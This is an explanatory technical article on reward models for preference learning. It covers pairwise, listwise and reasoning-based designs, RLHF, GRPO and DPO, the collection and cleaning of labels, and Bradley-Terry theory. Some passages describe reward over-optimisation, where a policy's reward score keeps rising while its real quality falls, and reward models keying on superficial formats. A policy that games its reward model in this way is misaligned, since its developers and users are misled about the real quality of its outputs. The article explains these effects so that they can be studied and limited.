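# Reward models for learning from preferences: pairwise, listwise and reasoning-based methods compared

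## What a reward model does and which choices define it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which responses people will prefer. Developers build one from human judgements about the output of a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a request, and then use its predictions to train or steer a language model. They need reward models because most requests have no answer key. A computer can test code or check a sum, but it has no such check for advice, a summary or a difficult letter. People cannot grade every response that a training run produces, so the reward model predicts how they would judge the rest.

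### From a person's judgement to a better language model

The process begins when a language model writes several responses to the same prompt (the text a user sends) and a person compares them. Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a white cotton shirt, and one person ranks four responses like this:

| Response | Content | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| A | Blot the stain, rinse in cold water, soak in detergent for half an hour, wash; no tumble dryer until the stain has gone | 1 |
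| B | The same steps, buried in a page on the chemistry of wine pigments | 2 |
| C | Try washing it, or ask a dry cleaner | 3 |
| D | Iron the shirt on high heat to lift the wine out: confident, well written and wrong, since heat sets the stain | 4 |

Developers then train an existing language model, called the backbone, so that its judgements reproduce rankings like this one. In the most common design, they replace the part of the backbone that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. For the wine prompt, the scores might be 2.0 for A, 1.6 for B, −0.4 for C and −1.2 for D. Only the gaps between these scores are meaningful. A ranking doesn't show whether the responses are all good or all poor, so adding 10 to every score would fit it equally well.

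The simplest use of the scores is best-of-N. The policy, which is the language model that developers want to improve, generates N responses, and the user sees only the one with the highest score, which here is A. This doesn't change the policy, but each request requires generating N responses instead of one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) raised N as high as 60,000 to test how far selection can go before higher scores stop meaning better responses.

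Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the policy. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. The cycle then repeats. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy's response probabilities move away from the starting model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added this penalty to limit reward over-optimisation, in which a policy's score keeps rising while its real quality falls.

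One such algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, 64 in that work. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (a measure of spread). The group average replaces the second large model that an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains for the same purpose. On the wine prompt the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 1.34, so A gets +1.12, B +0.82, C −0.67 and D −1.27, and training pushes the policy towards A and B. Adding 10 to every score would leave these figures unchanged, which is why GRPO suits reward models that learned from comparisons. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO runs often use many responses per prompt because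 each response is scored only relative to the others in its group.

### Where the method came from

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with Atari games and simulated robots, not text. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. A reward model learned from these choices, the policy learned from the reward model, and the contractors then compared clips of the policy's newer behaviour. They judged less than 1% of what the policy did. With about an hour of their time, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which nobody had an obvious formula. Other researchers had already trained systems on human ratings and rankings, but this work reduced the human time required enough to make such feedback practical for large neural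 networks.

Five years later Ouyang and colleagues applied the recipe to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote model answers and ranked four to nine responses per prompt. The researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on the rankings, then trained the policy with PPO using the reward model's scores. The contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

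### Three choices behind "pairwise" and "listwise"

InstructGPT also shows that calling a reward model "pairwise" can be ambiguous. Its labellers ranked whole lists of responses. Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into all the pairs it implies, six for four responses and 36 for nine, and trained the reward model with a pairwise loss (a loss is the quantity that training tries to make small). The finished model scores one response at a time without seeing any others, so "pairwise" describes its loss but not how it judges responses.

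Researchers often distinguish how a reward model produces its reward from how it scores candidates. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) and *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) both make this distinction. The form of the training label is a third choice, independent of the other two.

Labels can be choices between two responses, rankings, or ratings such as four out of five. Losses for pairwise choices usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to the other depends only on the difference between their scores. Losses for rankings often use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two responses. Losses for ratings measure the distance between the predicted and given ratings.

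A pointwise judge takes one response as input, a pairwise judge takes two and a listwise judge takes the whole list, regardless of the training loss. A scalar reward model outputs one number per response in a single pass, without generating text. A generative reward model gives its judgement as text, and a reasoning reward model is a generative one that has learned to write an analysis first.

Existing models combine these options. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), covers three of the models in the table: AceMath RM and PairJudge RM, which judge mathematics, and ArmoRM, a general model. DeepSeek-GRM is the model that Liu, Wang and colleagues built. The last column shows what each kind of model would output for the wine prompt, using invented figures.

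| Model | Label and loss | Responses seen at once | Writes an analysis first | Output for the wine prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's reward model | Rankings split into pairs; pairwise loss | One | No | A: 2.0 |
| AceMath RM | Judged lists; listwise loss | One | No | A: 1.7 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings; distance to the rating | One | No | A: 0.9 |
| PairJudge RM | Judgements on pairs, learned as text | Two | Yes | Remarks on A and B, then "A is better" |
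| DeepSeek-GRM | Best of several responses, or one rating | One, two or more | Yes | Criteria and critique, then A 9, B 7, C 4, D 1 |

After training, the three scalar models each take a prompt and one response and output one number, and the user repeats this for B, C and D. A listwise loss changes those numbers, but the model still computes each one from the prompt and that response alone.

DeepSeek-GRM's developers call it pointwise because it gives each response its own score, even though it can take all the responses in a single input. Classified by its input, it is a listwise judge whenever it receives more than two responses. Papers use both conventions, so readers have to check whether "pointwise" describes the input or the output.

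The middle column of the table largely determines how much computation scoring takes. *RewardAnything* (2025), which presents a listwise model, counts the calls needed for n responses: n for pointwise scoring, on the order of n² for pairwise comparison and one for listwise scoring. The four wine responses would need four calls pointwise, six pairwise (comparing every pair once) or one listwise. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a pairwise judge also has trouble rating a single response. They also note that a scalar model returns the same number however often it is run, while a generative model can write several different critiques whose scores can be added up. Generative models can therefore use extra computing time to reach a better judgement.

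Whether a reward model generates text and whether it reasons are separate choices. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe a generative variant that asks a language model whether a response is good and takes the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward, without any analysis. Liu, Xu and colleagues list a model, CLoud, that writes a critique as a generative model would, then outputs a number through a separate scoring part, as a scalar model would.

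### The reward hidden in direct preference optimisation

Preference training does not strictly need a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning: a high reward, minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, normally the policy as it was before preference training. The policy that best meets this goal has an exact formula. It multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by the exponential of the reward divided by β, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that formula for the reward gives

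$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where π(y | x) is the policy's probability of writing response y to prompt x, π_ref is the same for the reference model, and Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Because Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, it cancels when two responses to the same prompt meet in a pairwise loss. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, a procedure known as DPO. The trained policy then carries an implicit reward: response A scores well if preference training has made the policy more likely to write A than the reference model was. One can use this log-ratio to rank new responses, but Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, report that implicit rewards generally predict preferences less well than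 explicitly trained reward models.

### Four things "generalising" can mean

A reward model is useful only on responses that nobody has judged, so it needs to generalise. "Generalising" can refer to at least four situations, and success in one is weak evidence of how well the model will do in the others.

A reward model may face new tasks, as when one that learned from household questions like the wine stain has to judge Python code or a legal summary. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that many existing reward models, especially scalar ones, still struggle when the subject or difficulty of the prompts changes.

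During training, the policy may start to produce responses unlike those the labellers compared. If the labellers tended to like thorough answers, for example, the policy will drift towards longer and more assured responses than any they read, and the reward model will have to score those too. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe this as a shift from interpolation to extrapolation. Gao and colleagues measured the result in an artificial setting where a large "gold" reward model replaced the human judges. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and later fell. More preference data helps, but slowly. In the scaling law of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the distance a policy can usefully move from its starting point grows with the logarithm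 of the number of comparisons, so squaring that number only about doubles the distance.

A reward model's usefulness also depends on whose responses it learned from. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes reasoning judges trained on responses from either the policy in training or two other language models. All the judges improved on validation data like their training data, but those trained on other models' responses did not make the policy better at its tasks. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a more successful case, in which the reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps of training, on 25,600 responses per run. The questions had an answer key and 100 steps is a short run, so the result is little evidence of how a reward model would perform on matters of taste.

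A new user, whose preferences were not in the training data, might rank B above A because the chemistry interests them. In an early test, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. The predictions were 69.6% accurate, against 72.4% for labellers whose judgements were in the training set. The small drop shows that the model had not merely memorised individuals. But all the labellers had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so the test did not measure how well the model would serve somebody with quite different tastes.

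Finally, rewording a request should not change how a reward model ranks the responses. "Red wine on my white shirt, what now?" should not reverse the order of A and D. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the prompts and responses of a standard benchmark in 28 ways, from paraphrases and typing errors to extra quotation marks, chosen so that the better response stayed better. Leading scalar and generative models all lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance. In the original benchmark's mathematics problems, every correct solution put its final answer in a box and every wrong one put it under a heading. Swapping only these formats could reduce accuracy from above 95% to 73%, so part of the original score had evidently come from recognising the box.

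Even when two reward models are nearly identical, the one that generalises better to one kind of shift can generalise worse to another. Razin and colleagues trained explicit reward models and DPO-style implicit ones on the same data with the same loss, starting from the same six backbones. The implicit models did worse on paraphrased and translated responses, and as well or better on mathematics and code. Someone choosing between the two types by a single "out-of-distribution" score could therefore pick either one, depending on which shift the test contained.

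## Collecting and cleaning preference labels

Before training a reward model, developers have to decide what to ask annotators, the people or language models that supply the labels. The question determines what each label records and how much it costs.

### Four ways to ask

The table applies four common questions to the wine-stain responses from the previous section, with invented answers.

| Question | Possible answer | What the label records | Drawback |
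|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these two is better? | A, not D | The direction of one preference | No record of how far apart the two are |
| Rank all four | A, B, C, D | The direction of six preferences | The annotator has to read and weigh all four together |
| Rate each out of ten | 9, 8, 4, 1 | Order, gaps and overall level | Annotators use the scale differently |
| Which is better, and by how much? | A, slightly, over B | Direction and rough strength | An extra judgement, which people make unreliably |

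*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of having people choose between two responses. A team of fewer than 20 annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At that rate, they would have labeled roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs over the nine-month project. Some annotators were unpaid co-authors, so another team might pay more.

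Rankings yield more comparisons for the same amount of reading, but many of them follow from the others. If A beats B and B beats C, for example, the ranking already implies that A beats C. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, but 19 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any of the 362,880 possible orders, so the 36 pairs contain at most as much information as 19 such answers.

Only ratings record how good the responses are overall, but one annotator may give a seven to a response that another would give a five. Liu, Zeng and colleagues chose pairwise comparisons because they thought it impractical to hold people and language models to one shared standard.

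For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected both ratings and rankings. For each prompt, a labeller first saw four to nine responses separately, rated each from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The labeller then ranked them all. The researchers chose rankings to collect comparisons faster. Their training set had about 33,000 prompts and about ten times as many ranked pairs. Four fifths of the prompts came from customers, and labellers wrote the rest.

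The instructions also shaped the labels. The InstructGPT researchers told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same labeller could therefore prefer different responses at the two stages, and the reward model learned only from the labels that prioritised helpfulness.

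### How often annotators agree

The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who took no screening test and produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues cite a similar figure, 73%, for researchers who compared summaries in an earlier project.

Disagreement between labellers limits how accurately any reward model can predict their choices. The best a model can do is always predict the choice most labellers would make. If two labellers agree 72.6% of the time, this model's accuracy on one labeller's choices would be between 73%, if labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84%, if every pair divides them in the same proportion. The 72.4% accuracy of InstructGPT's reward model on these labellers' choices could therefore be close to the limit or as much as 11 points below it.

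Agreement also depends on the kind of question and on the annotator's tools. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used four procedures to relabel pairs that people had already verified, and counted how often each procedure reproduced the verified label.

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
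| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

Unaided people did worse than the combined procedures, particularly on facts, mathematics and code, where a search engine or a test run can show which answer is correct. The comparison somewhat favours those procedures, because the people who made the verified labels had also used search engines and language models. The comparison measures how consistently a procedure reproduces those labels, which may not match what users prefer.

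### Ties and near-ties

Many pairs have no clear winner. Liu, Zeng and colleagues often found pairs in which both responses asked for clarification of a vague request and differed only in phrasing. They discarded any pair that an annotator could not decide, and prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labellers to record ties between responses of similar quality, then dropped the ties before training.

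Forcing a choice on tied pairs would have added noise. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues mixed pairs that expressed opposite preferences in early experiments, the reward models tended to rely on irrelevant features such as text format. But discarding ties also loses information. A model trained without ties gets no direct evidence that two responses deserve similar scores, and a dataset of clear cases underrepresents matters of taste. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences.

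### If you already have ratings

A team with numerical ratings can train the reward model to predict them directly, or to predict the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compared these two methods mathematically. They treat a rating r of response y to prompt x as the sum of three parts:

$$r = f(x,y) + b(x) + \text{noise}.$$

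Here f is the part that depends on the response, and b is a shift that affects every response to that prompt equally, such as a rater's good mood. If s is the reward model's score, direct regression minimises the first of these squared errors and difference regression the second:

$$\big(s(x,y)-r\big)^2 \qquad\qquad \big([s(x,y)-s(x,y')]-[r-r']\big)^2$$

The shift b(x) appears in both r and r′, so it cancels when one subtracts them, without changing which response wins.

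Suppose the quality of a household tip depends only on how many practical steps it contains, with each step worth half a point. A rater scores two answers about a wine stain and two about a bicycle puncture, but adds two points to each of the wine-stain answers.

| Prompt | Steps in the answer | Fair rating | Rating given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine stain | 1 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Wine stain | 2 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
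| Puncture | 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Puncture | 4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The straight line that best fits the given ratings is 7.0 − 0.3 × steps. A model that learned this line would score answers with fewer steps higher, although the rater preferred the answer with more steps both times. Difference regression instead fits the rating gap within each prompt, which is 0.5 for one extra step, and recovers the correct value. This works only if the same rater judged both answers to a prompt. If a generous rater scores one answer and a strict rater the other, the gap also reflects their different standards.

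However, differencing discards every comparison between prompts. If all the wine answers had two steps and all the puncture answers four, the differences would contain no information about the value of a step, but direct regression could still estimate it by comparing the two prompts. When answers to the same prompt only rarely differ in their number of steps, difference regression uses a few noisy gaps, so its estimates vary more from one dataset to the next.

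For linear models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features, Lee and colleagues proved upper bounds on the error of each method. Without prompt-wide shifts, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\text{direct: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_0^2 d}{N^2} \qquad\qquad \text{differences: } \frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_C^2 d_C}{N^2}$$

where N is the number of ratings, σ² the variance of the noise and R the largest possible rating. The number of features is d, and d_C counts the independent ways in which features vary within prompts. The factor α₀ grows when some feature is rare in the data, and α_C grows when contrasts in some feature are rare within prompts. Either factor can be far larger than the other, so neither method always wins. Prompt-wide shifts add further terms to the direct bound only, and one of these does not shrink however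 many ratings the team collects.

Simulations by Lee and colleagues, with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt, show that the trade-off can be lopsided. They measured regret, the reward lost by picking the response the model scores highest instead of the best one. When 2% of responses supplied the crucial contrast, direct regression had lower regret by only 0.004 with no shift, while differencing had lower regret by 0.25 under the largest shift tested. When no response supplied the contrast, direct regression had lower regret by at least 0.57 at every size of shift.

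Lee and colleagues also tried real prompts. They trained linear scorers on top of a frozen language model and used three existing reward models in place of human raters. Differencing had clearly lower regret under all three reward models once each training prompt had at least 64 rated responses. With 512 responses per prompt, it reduced regret by 10 to 24%. Few teams will have people rate 64 answers to one question, so this is weak support for differencing on ordinary human ratings.

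A team can use its data to choose how to combine the two losses. Lee and colleagues mixed them in varying proportions and chose the mixture that best predicted rating differences on prompts held out from training. In their simulations, the regret was close to that of the better method, except where the crucial contrast was missing altogether. A team with one rating per prompt has no differences to use and must train directly.

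Difference regression keeps the size of the gap between two ratings. Converting the ratings into wins and losses discards it, so ratings of 9 and 8 produce the same label as 9 and 1. Lee and colleagues tested this conversion in a search for solutions to 100 competition mathematics problems. With a linear scorer, it led to 16 correct answers, compared with 15 for direct regression. With a small neural network, it led to 13, compared with 10. Each method had only one search run, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

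### Recovering the strength of a preference

Teams that collected only choices may still have clues to how strong each preference was. People tend to decide faster, and annotators are more likely to agree, when one option is much better. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn from such clues without assuming they are precise.

ResponseRank ranks comparisons instead of responses. Suppose one annotator preferred A to D after two seconds, A to C after four and A to B after eleven. ResponseRank sorts these comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds a fixed zero at the end of the list. It then trains the reward model to make the score gap between A and D the largest, followed by A and C, then A and B, with all three gaps above zero. The scores in the previous section fit this pattern, with gaps of 3.2, 2.4 and 0.4. The loss is a Plackett–Luce loss on the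 gaps, which becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss when the list has only one comparison.

Sorting each annotator's comparisons separately by response time prevents a slow reader from seeming to have weak preferences. The method uses only the order of the times, so one long pause has limited effect.

In simulations, ResponseRank needed only 61 to 83% of the dataset to match a Bradley–Terry model trained on all of it. Kaufmann and colleagues then used MultiPref, a dataset in which four crowdworkers judged each pair and marked their preference as slight or clear. They tested the resulting models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, whose prompts came from outside the training data. Ranking pairs by how much the four workers agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry model. The workers' stated preference strength added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.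 Response times did not help, possibly because workers also had to explain their choices and judge several separate qualities, which made the times a less accurate measure of preference strength.

ResponseRank needed about 30% fewer pairs than the Bradley–Terry model to reach the same score on RewardBench 2 when it used agreement between annotators as the clue. This helps a team that already collects several judgements per pair, but it would not justify going from one judgement to four, which quadruples the work of labelling each pair.

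### Cleaning 40 million pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs involved prompts or responses written by language models. They cleaned the pairs in two stages and trained the Skywork-Reward-V2 series of scalar reward models on the 26 million that remained.

The first stage used human annotators and covered fewer than a million pairs:

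1. Language models described each pair by its type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good response needed and how to judge it.
2. People checked pairs from a starting set of 80,000 with the help of these notes. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but made the final decision themselves. Their labels formed a "gold" set, while labels from language models formed a "silver" set.
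3. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.
4. For each gold pair, they retrieved similar unchecked pairs, taking more where the model had done badly: eight if it chose the wrong response, but only one if it gave the right response a probability of 90%.
5. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs by vote, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers added the new labels and repeated steps 3 to 5, for eight rounds in total.

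The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human annotators. The best reward model from the first stage checked each existing label, and language models judged the pairs where it disagreed with the label. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on human-verified labels alone. They kept a pair if its label matched the judgment of this second model and of either the first model or the language models. In a spot check, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and with 92% of the reversals they suggested.

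To measure how much the cleaning contributed, Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models on differently treated versions of the same growing pool. The scores are averages over several benchmarks.

| Treatment of the data | Starting set | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by language models and a reward model, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
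| Human guidance, with rejected labels reversed instead of removed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

In an early version of the dataset, adding another 12 million uncleaned pairs produced no improvement over the starting model. But about 290,000 cleaned pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

The quality of human labels also depended on the information and tools annotators had. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. Adding the notes from step 1 increased the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and other tools increased it to 3.2. A team with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from better instructions and tools than from additional labels.

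Some of the improvement may come from the cleaned data resembling the tests. Liu, Zeng and colleagues noticed that benchmark pairs tend to have an obvious winner, as do the pairs their annotators prioritised. A model trained on clear cases could do well on such benchmarks without improving as much on the close comparisons that users also present. Evidence from human judgements is narrower but also favours the series. On a private set of these judgements, its 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, against 74.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

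### Why different data spoils a comparison of methods

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also used one recipe to train a reward model on each of about 40 public preference datasets. The models' average scores ranged from 44.8 to 69.4. The lowest score came from a dataset devoted to harmful requests, but without it the scores still ranged from 55.5 to 69.4. Training on all the datasets combined gave 68.9, slightly less than training on the best one alone.

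These differences arose with no change of method. Cleaning the labels of a single pool moved the score by almost eleven points. So if one team's reasoning reward model scores 80 and another team's scalar model scores 76, and each team used its own data, the four-point gap is no evidence that reasoning helps. Comparing many models on a leaderboard doesn't average out the effect of the data either. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 highest-ranked models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, shared a base model or had very similar training data.

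To compare two methods fairly, researchers therefore have to train both on the same prompts, responses and labels. Even then, the way the data was cleaned can favour one method. The Skywork pipeline used scalar Bradley–Terry models to decide which labels to keep, so it may have removed or relabelled the pairs that are hardest for such models to fit. This could give a scalar model trained on the cleaned data an advantage over a reasoning model that would have handled those pairs well.

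## Training a scalar model on pairs

Developers who have pairwise labels ("this response beat that one") usually use them to train a scalar reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. InstructGPT's reward model and the Skywork-Reward-V2 series were trained this way.

### Procedure, loss and gradient

1. Remove the backbone's output layer, which predicts the next word. Just before that layer, the backbone has condensed everything it read into a long list of numbers, the hidden state.
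2. Attach a new output layer, the head, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the score. The head's weights start out random.
3. Run the prompt with the winning response through the network, then the same prompt with the losing response. This gives two scores, r_w and r_l.
4. Turn the difference between the scores into a predicted probability that the winner wins, and compute the loss.
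5. Adjust the weights of the head and the backbone to reduce the loss, then go on to the next pairs.

The probability in step 4 comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In their 1952 model, each option has a positive strength u, and option i beats option j with probability u_i/(u_i + u_j). A reward model's score is the logarithm of that strength, so u equals e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the winner's strength leaves only the difference between the scores:

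$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}} = \sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, and its gradient shows how the loss responds to each score:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w-r_l), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_w} = -\big(1-\sigma(r_w-r_l)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_l} = 1-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

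Training moves each score against its gradient, so the winner's score rises and the loser's falls by the same amount. That amount is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome.

If the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.4, the model gives the winner a 0.69 probability of being preferred, and the gradient of the loss with respect to each score has magnitude 0.31. The table shows the effect of one gradient step of size 1, applied directly to the scores.

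| | Winner | Loser | Gap | Predicted preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| After the update | 1.51 | 0.09 | 1.42 | 0.81 | 0.22 |

If the annotator had preferred the other response, the loss would have been 1.17 and the push 0.69, more than twice as strong as with the actual preference. In a real network, the update changes weights that all responses share, so it also changes the scores of other responses.

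The gradient that pushes the two responses' scores apart shrinks as the gap between them widens, but it never reaches zero. Unless some labels disagree, the model can always reduce the loss by widening the gap, which matters on unseen inputs.

### What the formula assumes about people

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give a set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every response has a true score. A randomly drawn annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two scores and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, with the same spread for all prompts and responses, then the share of annotators who pick a response follows the Bradley–Terry formula. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's closely related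 1927 model.

On this reading, the gap between two scores measures how widely people agree on which response is better, which can differ from how much better it is. If everyone slightly prefers A to B, A wins every comparison and the model learns a large gap.

Each response in a preference dataset also typically appears in only one pair. Chatbot leaderboards, which apply the same formula to whole language models, have far more comparisons per item. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. Estimating separate scores for N responses takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons, but a typical preference dataset has N/2. Reward modelling still works because the network computes each score from the hidden state, so what it learns from one pair carries over to similar responses. Sun and colleagues proved that the score differences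 learned by a small network on fixed features converge to the true ones as the number of pairs grows. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the true score varies smoothly with those features.

### Scores for different prompts are not comparable

The labels determine scores only up to an added constant, which can differ between prompts, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states in a formal proposition. Suppose two answers about a wine stain score 2.0 and 1.6, and two about a bicycle puncture score 0.5 and 0.1. If 10 were added to both puncture scores, the scores would fit the labels equally well. The labels don't determine which of these sets of scores the trained network will produce.

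These offsets are harmless in best-of-N and GRPO, but they undermine any fixed threshold, such as showing users only responses that score above 1.

One remedy is to have annotators compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that the theory allows this, and that it should make labels more accurate because the responses differ more in quality on average. In their example with normally distributed scores for each prompt, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and quadrupling the variance of the scores raises this to 77.8%. This argument depends on people being able to compare an answer about wine stains with one about punctures as reliably as they compare two answers about wine stains. Some of the additional correct labels may also reflect only which prompts are easier to answer well, which doesn't help to choose between two answers to the same prompt.

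### Preferences that run in a circle

Three people rank a brief answer (X), a thorough one (Y) and a friendly one (Z):

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Three people can each have consistent preferences, yet two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No set of single scores can reproduce these majority preferences because, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out, if X scores above Y and Y above Z, then X must score above Z.

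If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the loss is lowest when the three scores are equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair instead of 67%. Its average loss is 0.693, while a model that could represent the cycle would reach 0.637. More data of the same kind would not close this gap.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities for each pair. Each pair is weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Even when the real preferences do not follow a Bradley–Terry model, training on enough data therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to them, with the most weight on the most frequent comparisons.

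The choice of pairs can change the ranking. If the data contain ten times as many comparisons of X with Y as of either other pair, the best fit gives X a 64% chance of beating Y, close to the true 67%. But it gives Y only a 43% chance of beating Z, and Z only a 43% chance of beating X, even though majorities prefer Y to Z and Z to X.

A simulation by Pukdee and colleagues shows how the error persists. They trained on two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores, one that fit the Bradley–Terry model and one altered so that it did not. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the best-fitting scores in both cases, but the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second.

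Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley–Terry model is certain to hold if, for any given prompt, winners and losers are generated independently. The correct score is then the logarithm of the ratio of a response's frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Editing a bad response to make a good one breaks this condition, because the two share most of their text. The model may therefore not fit pairs built this way.

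Even a suitable model needs training pairs that cover the comparisons it will face later. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear heads on a frozen 8-billion-parameter backbone, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and tested them all on prompts from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Accuracy was 82% after training on UltraFeedback, 78% after training on SHP, and 74 to 75% after training on the two safety-focused datasets. Their measure of coverage was much lower for the safety datasets than for the other two. It was highest for SHP, but SHP also produced the smallest score gaps, which may explain why training on it gave lower accuracy than training on UltraFeedback.

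### A model that can represent cycles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single score with a short list of numbers. In the simplest version, each response i gets two numbers, a_i and b_i, and the preference for i over j depends on

$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - a_j b_i, \qquad P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(s(i \succ j)\big).$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so the two probabilities always add up to one. If b is the same for every response, s is proportional to a_i − a_j, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. If b varies, the preferences can form a cycle. With X at (1, 0), Y at (−0.5, 0.87) and Z at (−0.5, −0.87), three evenly spaced points on a circle, s is 0.87 for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, so each of these preferences has a probability of 70%.

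The network still reads one response at a time, so it needs no more calls than a scalar model. A pairwise judge can also represent cyclic preferences, but it needs many more calls for long lists.

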